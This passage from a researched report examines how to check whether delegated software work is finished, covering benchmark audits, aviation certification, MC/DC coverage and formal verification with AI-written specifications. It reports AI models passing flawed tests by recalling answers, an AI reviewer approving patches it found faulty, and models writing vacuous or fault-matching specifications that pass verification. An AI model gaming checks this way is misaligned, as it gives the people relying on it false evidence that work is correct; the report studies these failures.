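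METR's study from March 2026 is a better guide, though the models it tested are no longer new. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for issues in SWE-bench Verified. They decided whether they would merge each one into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below the models' automated test scores, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. METR's estimate that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes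 already includes the adjustment.

Some of these rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. Tests rarely check for these problems, and customers might never notice them. But maintainers also rejected passing changes that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, both of which tests are supposed to catch.

The low human baseline suggests that engineers disagree about when a change is ready. Much of this disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since maintainers rated the human-written changes as about 90% of the way to ready on average. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that it is unreasonable to assume a piece of software has a single true oracle, because one engineer's may differ from another's.

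The study differed from normal review because the agents got only one attempt and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The maintainers covered only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but that evidence largely disappeared when METR counted only the models that were the best when they were released.

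Several later studies suggest something similar, although none has used newer models to repeat METR's blind comparison. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers whether they would accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed the automated checks. For a change that only added tests, 79.5% would do so if a person had written it and 61.5% if an AI model had. The drop was largest for *refactoring*, which reorganises code without changing what it does. These answers measure reviewers' trust in AI-written changes, which may be lower than the changes deserve.

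Merging doesn't prove that a change succeeded either. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the agents' refactoring changes, including many that introduced new code-quality warnings. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at merged changes that were supposed to make programs faster. Only 18 of 30 delivered the improvement. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them couldn't show that the change had worked. This problem is easy to catch by running new tests on the old code first, where at least one should fail.

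AI reviewers can add another check, but they sometimes accept work even after noticing a fault. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a Claude Haiku model set to high effort accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. The model may have treated the behaviour in question as not required by the issue, although the study didn't test this explanation. If so, the reviewer and the test applied different requirements, and reading the code more carefully wouldn't have resolved the difference.

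### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good work, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR had used. Each task comes from an issue that a project has already resolved, and hidden tests check that a fix works and breaks nothing else. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, and they removed many unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the audited tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the unaudited tasks may have flaws too. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*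 (2025), Brand and Denain had examined 40 difficult tasks, found 14 invalid, and estimated that only 5–10% of all the tasks were flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One issue was a request for pylint, which checks Python code, to read *type hints*, notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality missing from the description. For example, the original fix for one mathematical function had resolved three issues. The tests covered all three, but the agent saw only one.

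The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would have merged. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected one. A flawed test may not have rejected any good patches if the agents that failed it also wrote bad code. METR's sample was also small and didn't focus on tasks that models find difficult.

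Some models pass flawed tests because they have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue report didn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The model may not have intended to cheat, but its pass is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar project.

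OpenAI responded by recommending a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

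If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%. The best score was about 10 points higher, so models must be passing some broken tasks. Some of these tasks may have tests that are too easy to pass, and in others a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests checked for.

OpenAI groups the flaws into four categories, which fairly closely match the kinds of requirements failure in human projects. The examples here are for the download button.

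| Flaw in the benchmark | Kind of requirements failure | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Wrong: the tests demand something that serves no need | The file must be called `orders_export`, though the owner doesn't care about its name | False alarm |
| Underspecified prompt | Missing from the request | The tests look for a tax column that nobody asked for | The agent fails for something it wasn't told |
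| Low-coverage tests | Missing from the tests | No test includes a cancelled item | Miss |
| Misleading prompt | Wrong or conflicting | The request says to leave out cancelled items, and the tests expect them in the file | A false alarm if the request is right |

The match isn't exact. A test may check for a tax column that the request didn't mention but accountants need, in which case the work is inadequate and the mistake is in the request. Ambiguity has no separate row, although OpenAI had found that some issue reports in the original SWE-bench had several valid readings and the tests accepted only one. Changed requirements are absent because each task is fixed at one point in a project's history.

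These flaws arose because the projects' developers wrote the issue reports for colleagues who could ask questions, and wrote the tests to check one particular fix. Neither was meant to give a stranger a full definition of the finished work. A shop owner who hands an agent an old support ticket and the existing test suite is likewise relying on material that wasn't written for that purpose.

AI agents have made such flaws easier to find. OpenAI's investigator agents could read the project's code, run the tests and study how other models had failed, which helped them tell a real gap in the request from one that nearby code would fill. The human reviewers agreed with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. The biggest difference was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers identified as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the agents' review.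 That may be because a missing test, unlike an unfair one, produces no failed attempts to investigate.

Before delegating the download button, the owner could ask an agent to compare the request with the tests and list anything that appears in only one of them. The agent should find the tax column within minutes, but it would be less likely to notice that returned goods are missing, because neither the request nor the tests mention them.

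## What must safety-critical software show before it is accepted?

If the tests for an aircraft's flight controls miss something, people may die, so regulators want more than a list of passing tests. Developers of airliner software usually satisfy them by following DO-178C, a set of guidelines that industry and regulators wrote together. It covers where the tests came from, who checked the work, and which parts of the program the tests exercised.

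DO-178C came out at the end of 2011. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* describes the changes to the core of the previous version, DO-178B, as relatively modest. The explanations below were written for DO-178B but still apply in outline.

### From severity to objectives

Regulators don't certify airborne software separately. They approve a whole aircraft or engine, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems. Engineers first work out what would happen if each function failed, which includes doing the wrong thing as well as doing nothing. The worst effect determines the software's level. This table combines information from Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, and Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, which NASA published:

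| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely | 1 in a billion | 66 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | 65 | Statement and decision |
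| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | Statement |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | – | None | None |

The objectives say what developers must achieve and mostly leave the method to them. In outline, the work goes like this:

1. Engineers turn the system's requirements into software requirements, and then into more detailed ones that a programmer can work from. If a new requirement emerges during design, they have to consider its effect on the safety of the whole system.
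2. They link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Reviewers can also follow the links backwards, from a piece of code to the reason it exists.
3. Testers write tests from the requirements, covering both normal and abnormal conditions.
4. Someone checks that every requirement has adequate tests.
5. The testers measure which code those tests exercised, and account for the rest.

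People outside the development team must carry out some of these checks. In the United States, engineers who work for the manufacturers but are approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) do much of the oversight. Rushby admits that this looks like a conflict of interest, but notes that these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would.

Tests have to come from the requirements because tests based on the code tend to pass even where the code is wrong. A tester who starts from the code also can't notice that the programmer forgot a requirement.

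### Three measures of coverage

*Structural coverage* is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests exercise. Take a simplified, invented rule for the ground spoilers in the Warsaw landing, the wing panels that destroy lift. They should extend when

$$A \text{ and } (B \text{ or } C)$$

where $A$ means that the engines are at idle, $B$ that both main landing gear legs carry a load, and $C$ that the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots. In DO-178B's vocabulary, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are *conditions* and the whole expression is a *decision*.

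*Statement coverage* requires every statement in the program to run at least once. One test in which the spoilers extend would be enough here.

*Decision coverage* also requires every decision to come out true in at least one test and false in at least one other. The tests TTF and FTF would be enough, where the letters give the values of $A$, $B$ and $C$ in order, with T for true and F for false. But a program that checked only the engines and ignored the landing gear would pass both tests.

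*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, adds that each condition must take both values, and that the tests must show each one changing the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Engines at idle ($A$) | Legs loaded ($B$) | Wheels fast ($C$) | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Extend |
| FTF | False | True | False | Stay in |
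| TFF | True | False | False | Stay in |
| TFT | True | False | True | Extend |

The first two tests differ only in $A$, and the outcome changes. The outcome also changes between TTF and TFF, which differ only in $B$, and between TFF and TFT, which differ only in $C$.

Testing every combination of three conditions would take eight tests. In general, $n$ separate conditions have $2^n$ combinations, while modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs at least $n+1$ tests. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a decision with 36 inputs. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests. Decisions with so many conditions are rare. In the Level A software of five airborne systems, about 81% of some 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, and six had more than 20.

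MC/DC can still miss a simple mistake. If the programmer left the brackets out of the spoiler rule, it would become "A and B or C", which in many programming languages means "(A and B) or C". The spoilers would then extend whenever the wheels turned fast enough, including during take-off. All four tests would still pass, and they would achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code too. Replacing FTF with FFT, which also satisfies MC/DC, would expose the mistake.

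A tester working from the requirements would probably have included a take-off anyway, which is a good reason to use coverage to judge the tests rather than to choose them. Hayhurst and colleagues list "expecting MC/DC to find errors" among the common misunderstandings of MC/DC.

They also show that MC/DC does little to check numeric values. If a program should switch something on above 2,500 feet, tests at 25 feet and 32,000 feet satisfy MC/DC, but a program that switches at 10,000 feet would pass them too. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 feet would show whether the threshold is right.

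### What unexercised code reveals

When tests written from the requirements don't reach some of the code, somebody has to find out why. Suppose the online shop's export contains a section for gift cards that no test runs. There are three likely explanations:

- **A missing test.** The requirements mention gift cards, but nobody tested them. The shop needs another test.
- **A missing requirement.** The programmer realised that gift cards affect the total and dealt with them without telling anyone. The owner should decide whether the programmer got it right, and then someone can write down the requirement and test it.
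- **Code nobody asked for.** The programmer copied the section from another shop's software. Someone should probably delete it.

To satisfy DO-178B, a test of the gift card code must come from a requirement. A test that simply runs the code raises the coverage figure but leaves the question unanswered.

Rushby points out that MC/DC serves two purposes besides thorough testing. Tests written from requirements can reach nearly every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so the criterion pushes developers to write detailed requirements. MC/DC also exposes code that seems unreachable but might run in circumstances nobody foresaw. A tool that generated tests from the code could achieve the same coverage without serving either purpose.

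Coverage can't reveal a need that is missing from both the requirements and the code, so the export could reach 100% coverage and still ignore returned goods.

### Is MC/DC worth the cost?

There isn't much public evidence on whether testing to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) finds more errors. On the attitude-control software of NASA's HETE-2 satellite, extra tests written to achieve MC/DC found important errors that functional testing had missed, but they took about 40% of the testing time. This is a single project, and extra tests of another kind might also have found errors.

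Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many respondents to an industry survey called the requirement difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant. Hayhurst and Veerhusen attribute some of the difficulty to a lack of information about how to meet it. Rushby says that DO-178B removes coding errors "at great cost", but he gives no figure, and companies don't publish the internal data that researchers would need to calculate one. DO-178C lets developers reduce the burden by replacing certain tests with mathematical proofs, as Moy, Ledinot and colleagues explain in *Testing or Formal Verification*.

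### When certified software fails

When Rushby wrote in 2011, no crash in passenger service had been blamed on a software error, though there had been one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. Rushby concluded from the incident reports, supported by anecdotal evidence, that essentially all flight software failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Lutz's study of spacecraft errors also pointed to requirements, though it covered errors found in testing.

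Incident reports suggest that certification is much better at removing coding errors than requirements errors. That makes sense, because most of its objectives concern whether the code matches its requirements. The reports don't show that programmers of flight software rarely make coding errors, because they leave out the mistakes that developers caught before delivery.

Factors outside DO-178B may also explain much of the safety record. Airlines' suppliers are few and experienced, aircraft designs change slowly, and investigators study every accident. Rushby says nobody knows exactly how well the guidelines work, or why.

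One puzzle is how more evidence of correctness could make failures a hundred times rarer. Rushby's answer uses the idea of *perfect* software, which would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Perfection is relative to the requirements the software should have had, while correctness is relative to the ones it was given. Since perfect software doesn't fail,

$$P(\text{fails}) \le P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

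Aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software is certain to fail. Keeping the chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion would then require the chance of imperfection to be about one in a billion too. Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves this. Known incidents suggest a failure rate of perhaps one in 10 million hours, or worse, and extensive testing of complete aircraft plausibly keeps the chance that imperfect software fails below one in 1,000. On those rough figures, the chance that Level A software is imperfect could be as high as one in 10,000.

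### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading led a system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was meant to push the nose down when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too steep.

In the safety assessment, Boeing followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air crew in the first crash took longer and faced repeated activations they didn't understand. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, also found that events in the two crashes didn't match Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to the failure.

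Boeing had classed unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Indonesia's investigators, whose report AirInsight quotes, say that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. A catastrophic rating would also have prevented Boeing from letting MCAS depend on one sensor, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A "major" failure is allowed to happen once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could therefore have 12 such failures a year, which is acceptable only if pilots can reliably deal with them.

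The requirements also changed during development. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified. According to Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019), an international panel of regulators found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function".

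In its review before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it moved the tail. All three were decisions about what MCAS should do, so tests based on them would have passed, however thoroughly they covered the code. The redesigned system compares two sensors and activates only once for each event.

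The case also involved failures beyond the requirements themselves. Boeing said in 2019 that the display software had not met the requirement to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The warning worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators also criticised this, and blamed the airline's maintenance, the pilots and a company that had supplied a component.

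Boeing based the "major" rating on an assumption about pilots, and used that rating to decide how much analysis the failure needed. A more thorough analysis might have shown that the assumption was wrong. The shop could make the same mistake when checking delegated work if it treated the download button as low-risk because it only produces a spreadsheet, and then skipped the review that would have revealed the home addresses in it.

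### Components that learn from data

Much of this process does not work for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that every input exercises all of the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The network's behaviour depends on numbers learned from examples, and nobody can trace any of them to a requirement.

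Regulators still expect requirements for what the whole component must do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed the idea of *learning assurance* to replace some of the missing evidence. Developers must show that their data represents the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, test the trained network on separate data, and estimate how well it will handle new inputs. They must also show that the network resists small disturbances and still performs properly on the aircraft's computer. The training data therefore serves partly as a specification, and a gap in it can have the same effect as a missing requirement.

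EASA plans at first to accept only networks that finish learning before they go into service, and none at Levels A or B. The FAA is working case by case. An early example is a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude. It is Level D software because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so testers can presumably check its output against the algorithm's. A network that detects obstacles in camera images has no such algorithm for comparison.

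SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are drafting a standard that the two regulators hope to share. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) says the first version will stop at Level C and exclude systems that keep learning in use. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft in late October, with a target of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is also concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and doesn't say enough about evaluating the finished one.

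EASA is meanwhile writing its own rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and in June 2026 it published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and to operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). Neither the shared standard nor this guidance yet gives developers a settled way to certify a learned component for the most critical functions.

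An AI agent that writes ordinary code is a different case, because people can still trace that code to requirements and measure its coverage. Developers do not certify most compilers, the programs that translate code into a form the computer can run. They test the translated program instead. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools, saying that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. On that basis, an agent could write the spoiler code without special approval if engineers checked everything it produced, but an agent whose review replaced the engineers' checks would need approval.

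## How far does formal specification make completion checkable?

DO-178C lets developers replace certain tests with proofs because a proof can cover every possible input. To write one, engineers first need a *formal specification*, a mathematical description of what the program must do. A *machine-checked proof* is an argument that the program meets this specification, written in enough detail for another program to check each step.

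It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model writes the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model's nonsense does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. "The checker accepts the proof" is about as objective as a completion condition can be, but it shows only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

### Specifying a sorting program

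Sorting is an S-type task in Lehman's classification, so it should suit this method well. Suppose a program takes a list $x$ and returns a list $y$. An obvious specification is that the output is in order:

$$y_i \le y_j \text{ whenever } i < j$$

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The specification must also require that $y$ is a rearrangement of $x$, with every value appearing as often as it does in $x$. For a list of numbers, these two conditions rule out every wrong answer.

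A short proof can show that a program correctly sorts lists of any length. Suppose the program finds the smallest item and swaps it into first place, then finds the smallest remaining item and swaps it into second place, and so on. Each swap leaves the list a rearrangement of the input. After $k$ rounds, the first $k$ places hold the $k$ smallest items in order, and the next round extends this to $k+1$. When the program reaches the end, the whole list is in order.

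Proof attempts can also find bugs that tests miss. In 2015 de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that the sorting routine in Java's standard library, which programmers had relied on for years, couldn't crash. They discovered that it could crash on certain very long lists.

The two conditions can still let through a program that nobody would want. The table adds one condition at a time:

| Specification | A bad program that meets it |
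|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list every time |
| It is also a rearrangement of the input | Tries every arrangement until one is in order |
| The program also finishes within a set number of steps | Jumbles orders that have the same date |
| Equal items also keep their original order | Puts "Émile" after "Zoe" |

Twenty items have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, so a program that tried a billion a second could take 77 years. Swapping equal items makes no difference in a list of plain numbers, but it matters if the online shop sorts orders by date and customers expect same-day orders to stay in sequence. The last program compares characters by their numeric codes, so it sorts "É" after "Z". All these gaps are easy to close once somebody notices them, but the proof checker won't detect them.

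### Industrial successes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification describes. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports 7,500 lines of verified C and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof took about 20 person-years, and the whole project about 25, including a lot of new research and tools.

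The 2009 proof left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code, and assumed that the compiler worked. The developers later proved that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. The seL4 project still warns that the proved properties may not cover everything users expect of the kernel.

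CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program requires. In 2009, Xavier Leroy, who led the work, estimated that it had taken about three person-years. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) then ran randomly generated C programs through CompCert and other compilers to see where the results disagreed. They reported more than 325 bugs across all the compilers, and those in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. In a passage that the seL4 project quotes, they say that the latest version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

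Paris Metro Line 14 has run without drivers since 1998. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers turn an abstract specification into code in small steps, proving each step correct. According to Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, the project produced 86,000 lines of code and needed about 27,800 proofs. Software tools found more than 90% of them automatically, and the rest took about seven person-months. The developers skipped the usual tests of individual components.

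Amazon uses a method that takes less work because it checks designs instead of code. Its engineers describe a system in a language called TLA+, and a program explores every state that a small version of the system can reach. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) explains that TLA+ treats a system as a set of behaviours, each a sequence of states, such as a traffic light turning green, yellow and red. Engineers can then check a property such as "no more than one light is ever green".

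Newcombe and colleagues (2015) report that model checking a TLA+ specification uncovered a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that occurred only after a sequence of 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had missed it. Engineers got useful results within two or three weeks of starting to learn TLA+. But the method doesn't prove that the code follows the design, and it doesn't cover systems larger than the ones it explores.

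Developers in the first three projects verified a fairly small, central piece of software with a stable interface. CompCert's developers could base their specification on the C standard, seL4's on earlier kernels of the same family, and Line 14's on railway safety rules. A failure in any of the three systems could do enough damage to justify years of work. Amazon's designs were newer and changed faster, which may be why a method that takes weeks suited them better.

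The developers chose these projects partly because they suited formal methods, so the successes show what careful specification can achieve under good conditions. They are weak evidence of how well it would work for the shop's order export.

### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. They found 16, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. None were protocol bugs, which are common in unverified systems. Most were in the thin layer of ordinary code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. In one system, a crash while the server was saving a snapshot could lose data. A few of the other bugs were in the specifications or the verification tools.

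These proofs depended on domain assumptions about the surrounding software, and some of the assumptions were false. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent example, in which a verified version of zlib, a compression library, was tested with many unusual inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow, where a program writes outside its allotted memory. The fault was in the supporting code that Lean programs depend on.

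One response is to prove more of the system. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux process running a compiled program. Because the proof is about the machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler. The proof still relies on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

Readers also have to find out what a proof assumes. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed one published verification project and listed its assumptions, which included that memory is consistent and that certain lookup tables are correct. In Lean, authors can declare an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

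### What AI has changed

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on many random inputs and check for crashes. The researchers turned each test into a statement about every input up to a set size, and Claude wrote the proof.

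Claude proved that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The work took a few weeks.

The proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, and in those cases the proofs apply to the repaired code. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that Claude couldn't prove correct, so 123 is the number of successes, not attempts.

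OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of seL4's proofs in 2009. Keles says they run to a billion lines. Nobody will read them all, which is fine if the checker is sound.

This greatly reduces the work of proof, but most of these properties are much weaker than seL4's. The seL4 proof establishes what the kernel does in every situation, while a no-crash proof mainly rules out certain behavior. A library that returned an empty result for every input would satisfy a no-crash property, just as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. Some fuzz tests check more, for example that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

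Avoiding crashes is an implicit test oracle, so nobody needed to know what the libraries were for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with the harder case of *logic bugs*, where software breaks unstated rules about how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an export that lists cancelled items at full price has a logic bug even if someone has proved that it never crashes.

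According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib data format. This is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes, but again somebody else had already written the requirements.

### Do AI-written specifications match the intent?

Several studies have asked AI models to write the formal specification too. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave models 581 programming-contest problems in ordinary English. The researchers then ran each specification as a program to see whether it accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid or wrong ones. Many of the difficult test cases came from contestants trying to break each other's solutions.

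The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every check on 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications accepted everything they should on 77% of problems, but only 58% also rejected everything they should. A specification that accepts incorrect examples can therefore look fine if people test it only on correct ones.

Writing a specification was often harder for GPT-5.3 Codex than writing the program. It could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. When it judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were wrong.

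Other studies give very different success rates. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of only 28%. Its method requires an AI model to prove that a specification accepts a long list of correct examples. The best model managed this for only 30% of specifications written by experts, so the low score probably reflects the models' weakness at writing proofs more than flaws in the specifications they generate.

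At the other extreme, ScienceToStartup summarises a study in which Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of problems. A stricter method, which compares each specification with a reference version, also accepted 81.3%.

All three studies used small programming problems whose English descriptions were meant to be complete, so they measured how well a model translates a clear request into logic. The shop owner's request for a button isn't clear, so even a perfect translation would have the same six gaps.

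### Proofs of almost nothing

When an AI model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can finish the task by proving something trivial. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) studied this in Dafny, a language in which programmers attach conditions to code and a verifier checks them. They had Claude Opus 4.7 follow an existing method for generating Dafny programs. On one set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no condition on the result, so the verifier had checked only other things, such as that the program would finish.

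The model followed the pattern of the example in its instructions, which also had no condition on the result, so it may not have been taking a shortcut. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" figure.

They also built their own system, which rejects a program unless its conditions refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of the fully verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Faults in the translation to another language or in the tests could explain some of these failures, but so could a weak specification. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it.

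On the harder benchmark, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 41% of these had specifications that also passed a check for correctness. The other programs may well be correct, but their proofs are poor evidence of it.

A model given faulty code may write a specification that fits the fault. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement and a C program without revealing whether the program was correct. Verification should have failed for the 903 of 1,403 programs that were wrong, but some passed because the specification was too weak or described what the faulty code did. More elaborate prompts didn't fully solve this. The formal specifications were also worse at predicting whether the code met the requirement than a method in which the model reasoned in ordinary language.

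Smaller models also write weak specifications. *Re:Form (2025)* analysed 115 failures by a small model trained to write Dafny, and 60 of them were weak specifications. Many of these programs passed the verifier, but their conditions were weaker than those in the reference version.

### Is judging the specification now the scarce work?

If AI makes proofs easy to produce, the difficult part should be deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this has already happened. Their example is an Anthropic engineer who had Claude write a formal model of some of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this a good way to find bugs, but not a way to determine whether the code is correct. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with specifications and so has an interest in this view, but the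 studies of AI-written specifications mostly support it.

Some programs are still hard to prove correct. Vempaty and colleagues' system produced a fully verified program in only 22% of its attempts on the harder benchmark. Newer models have overtaken the one it used, so the rate is probably higher now, but large programs with demanding specifications may still take a lot of work to prove. For the download button, an agent could plausibly prove that, for any order history, every total equals the sum of the uncancelled items.

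Judging the specification can also be easy. People readily agree that a library shouldn't crash, and a published standard or an older version of a program can settle thousands of details. The argument is strongest for new software, which has no such reference.

Computers can also help judge specifications. Agarwal and colleagues caught many bad ones by running them on wrong outputs. An agent could look for the most useless program that meets a specification, such as one that returns an empty list, and show the result to the person who asked for the work, who can see that it's empty without knowing how to read formal logic.

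Only the user can confirm that a specification matches their intent, so *Intent Formalization (2026)* proposes asking the user a few well-chosen questions. In a system called TiCoder, these questions are tests that the user approves or rejects. This takes much less time than reading a specification, but the user can judge only the cases the system generates.

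## How can work on speed, security and maintainability be finished?

If an agent proves that every total in the online shop's export is correct, nobody needs to work on the totals again until the requirements change. But the owner also wants the export to be fast, safe from strangers and easy for the next programmer to change. These are *quality attributes*, properties of how well a system works, and work on them has no obvious end.

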